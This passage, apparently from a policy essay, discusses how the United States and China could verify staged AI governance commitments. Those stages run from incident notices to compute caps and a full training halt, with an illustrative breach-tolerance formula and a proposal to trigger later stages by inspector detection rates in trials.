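| Halt all training | That no training is happening anywhere | Shutdowns at known sites, with intelligence to look for others |

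The formula helps explain this order. A commitment can tolerate undetected breaches up to

p = (B − K/T) / L

These values are invented, except that the row for the cap repeats the earlier example. The wait is three years in each case.

| Commitment | B | L | K | Highest tolerable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Advance declaration | 4 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Computing cap | 10 | 30 | 5 | 28% |
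| Full halt | 20 | 150 | 15 | 10% |

Governments can start notifying each other of incidents with almost no verification, because neither side gives up anything while it waits for a report. If one government conceals an accident, the other is usually no worse off than it was without a promise to report. The main danger is that officials may treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing went wrong.

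Requiring countries to declare large training runs in advance is more demanding, but it still lets both countries train. Daley calls this a weaker agreement than a cap but thinks it could still reduce surprise. The verifier has to detect that a large run is taking place but not necessarily establish exactly how many operations it used, so the available tools are better suited to checking declarations than a cap. The size that triggers a declaration would need regular review, though, because a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computing when it answers questions.

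A cap needs much better evidence. The company has a reason to understate its total or present one training run as several, and if it succeeds, a rival that obeys the limit falls behind. Until checks on training improve, the governments could set the cap at half the level that worries them, a margin like the one Baker and colleagues suggest. This would make small errors less harmful but would also stop some safe training.

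A full halt leaves the least room for error because even one hidden run could give whoever cheated a large advantage. Turning off every data centre makes the halt easier to confirm at known sites but doesn't make unknown sites easier to find. A halt that let inference continue would avoid much of the economic damage, but inspectors would have to prove that thousands of working chips were never training.

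#### Moving from one stage to the next

The two governments could adopt these commitments in stages, starting with incident notices and a trial of advance declarations. Asia Society doesn't expect the process to produce a single arms-control treaty, and smaller commitments would give both countries time to create the institutions they lack. The trial could cover a few commercial data centres in each country and include planted violations to measure how many the inspectors find.

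Test results would be a better trigger for the next stage than a date. The governments might agree, for instance, to adopt a cap once independent teams had caught at least 80% of the planted training runs in two separate trials. If a later test exposed a serious flaw, they would return to advance declarations until engineers had fixed it. This would remove the cap before an honest country had to rely on a broken check, without ending the agreement.

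A country that liked a weak early stage could block the next one by disputing the tests or refusing to fund them. Early equipment and rules should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps three years, unless both governments renew them. Incident notices could continue regardless, because they depend little on the equipment. Expiry would put some pressure on both sides to improve the system, but only if each would rather keep the agreement than lose it. China would have little reason to keep an agreement that only committed it to staying behind, so the later stages would have to offer it something more, such as access to chips or room to catch up under the cap. The United States would want stronger checks in return, and might reasonably insist on having them before it supplied the chips.
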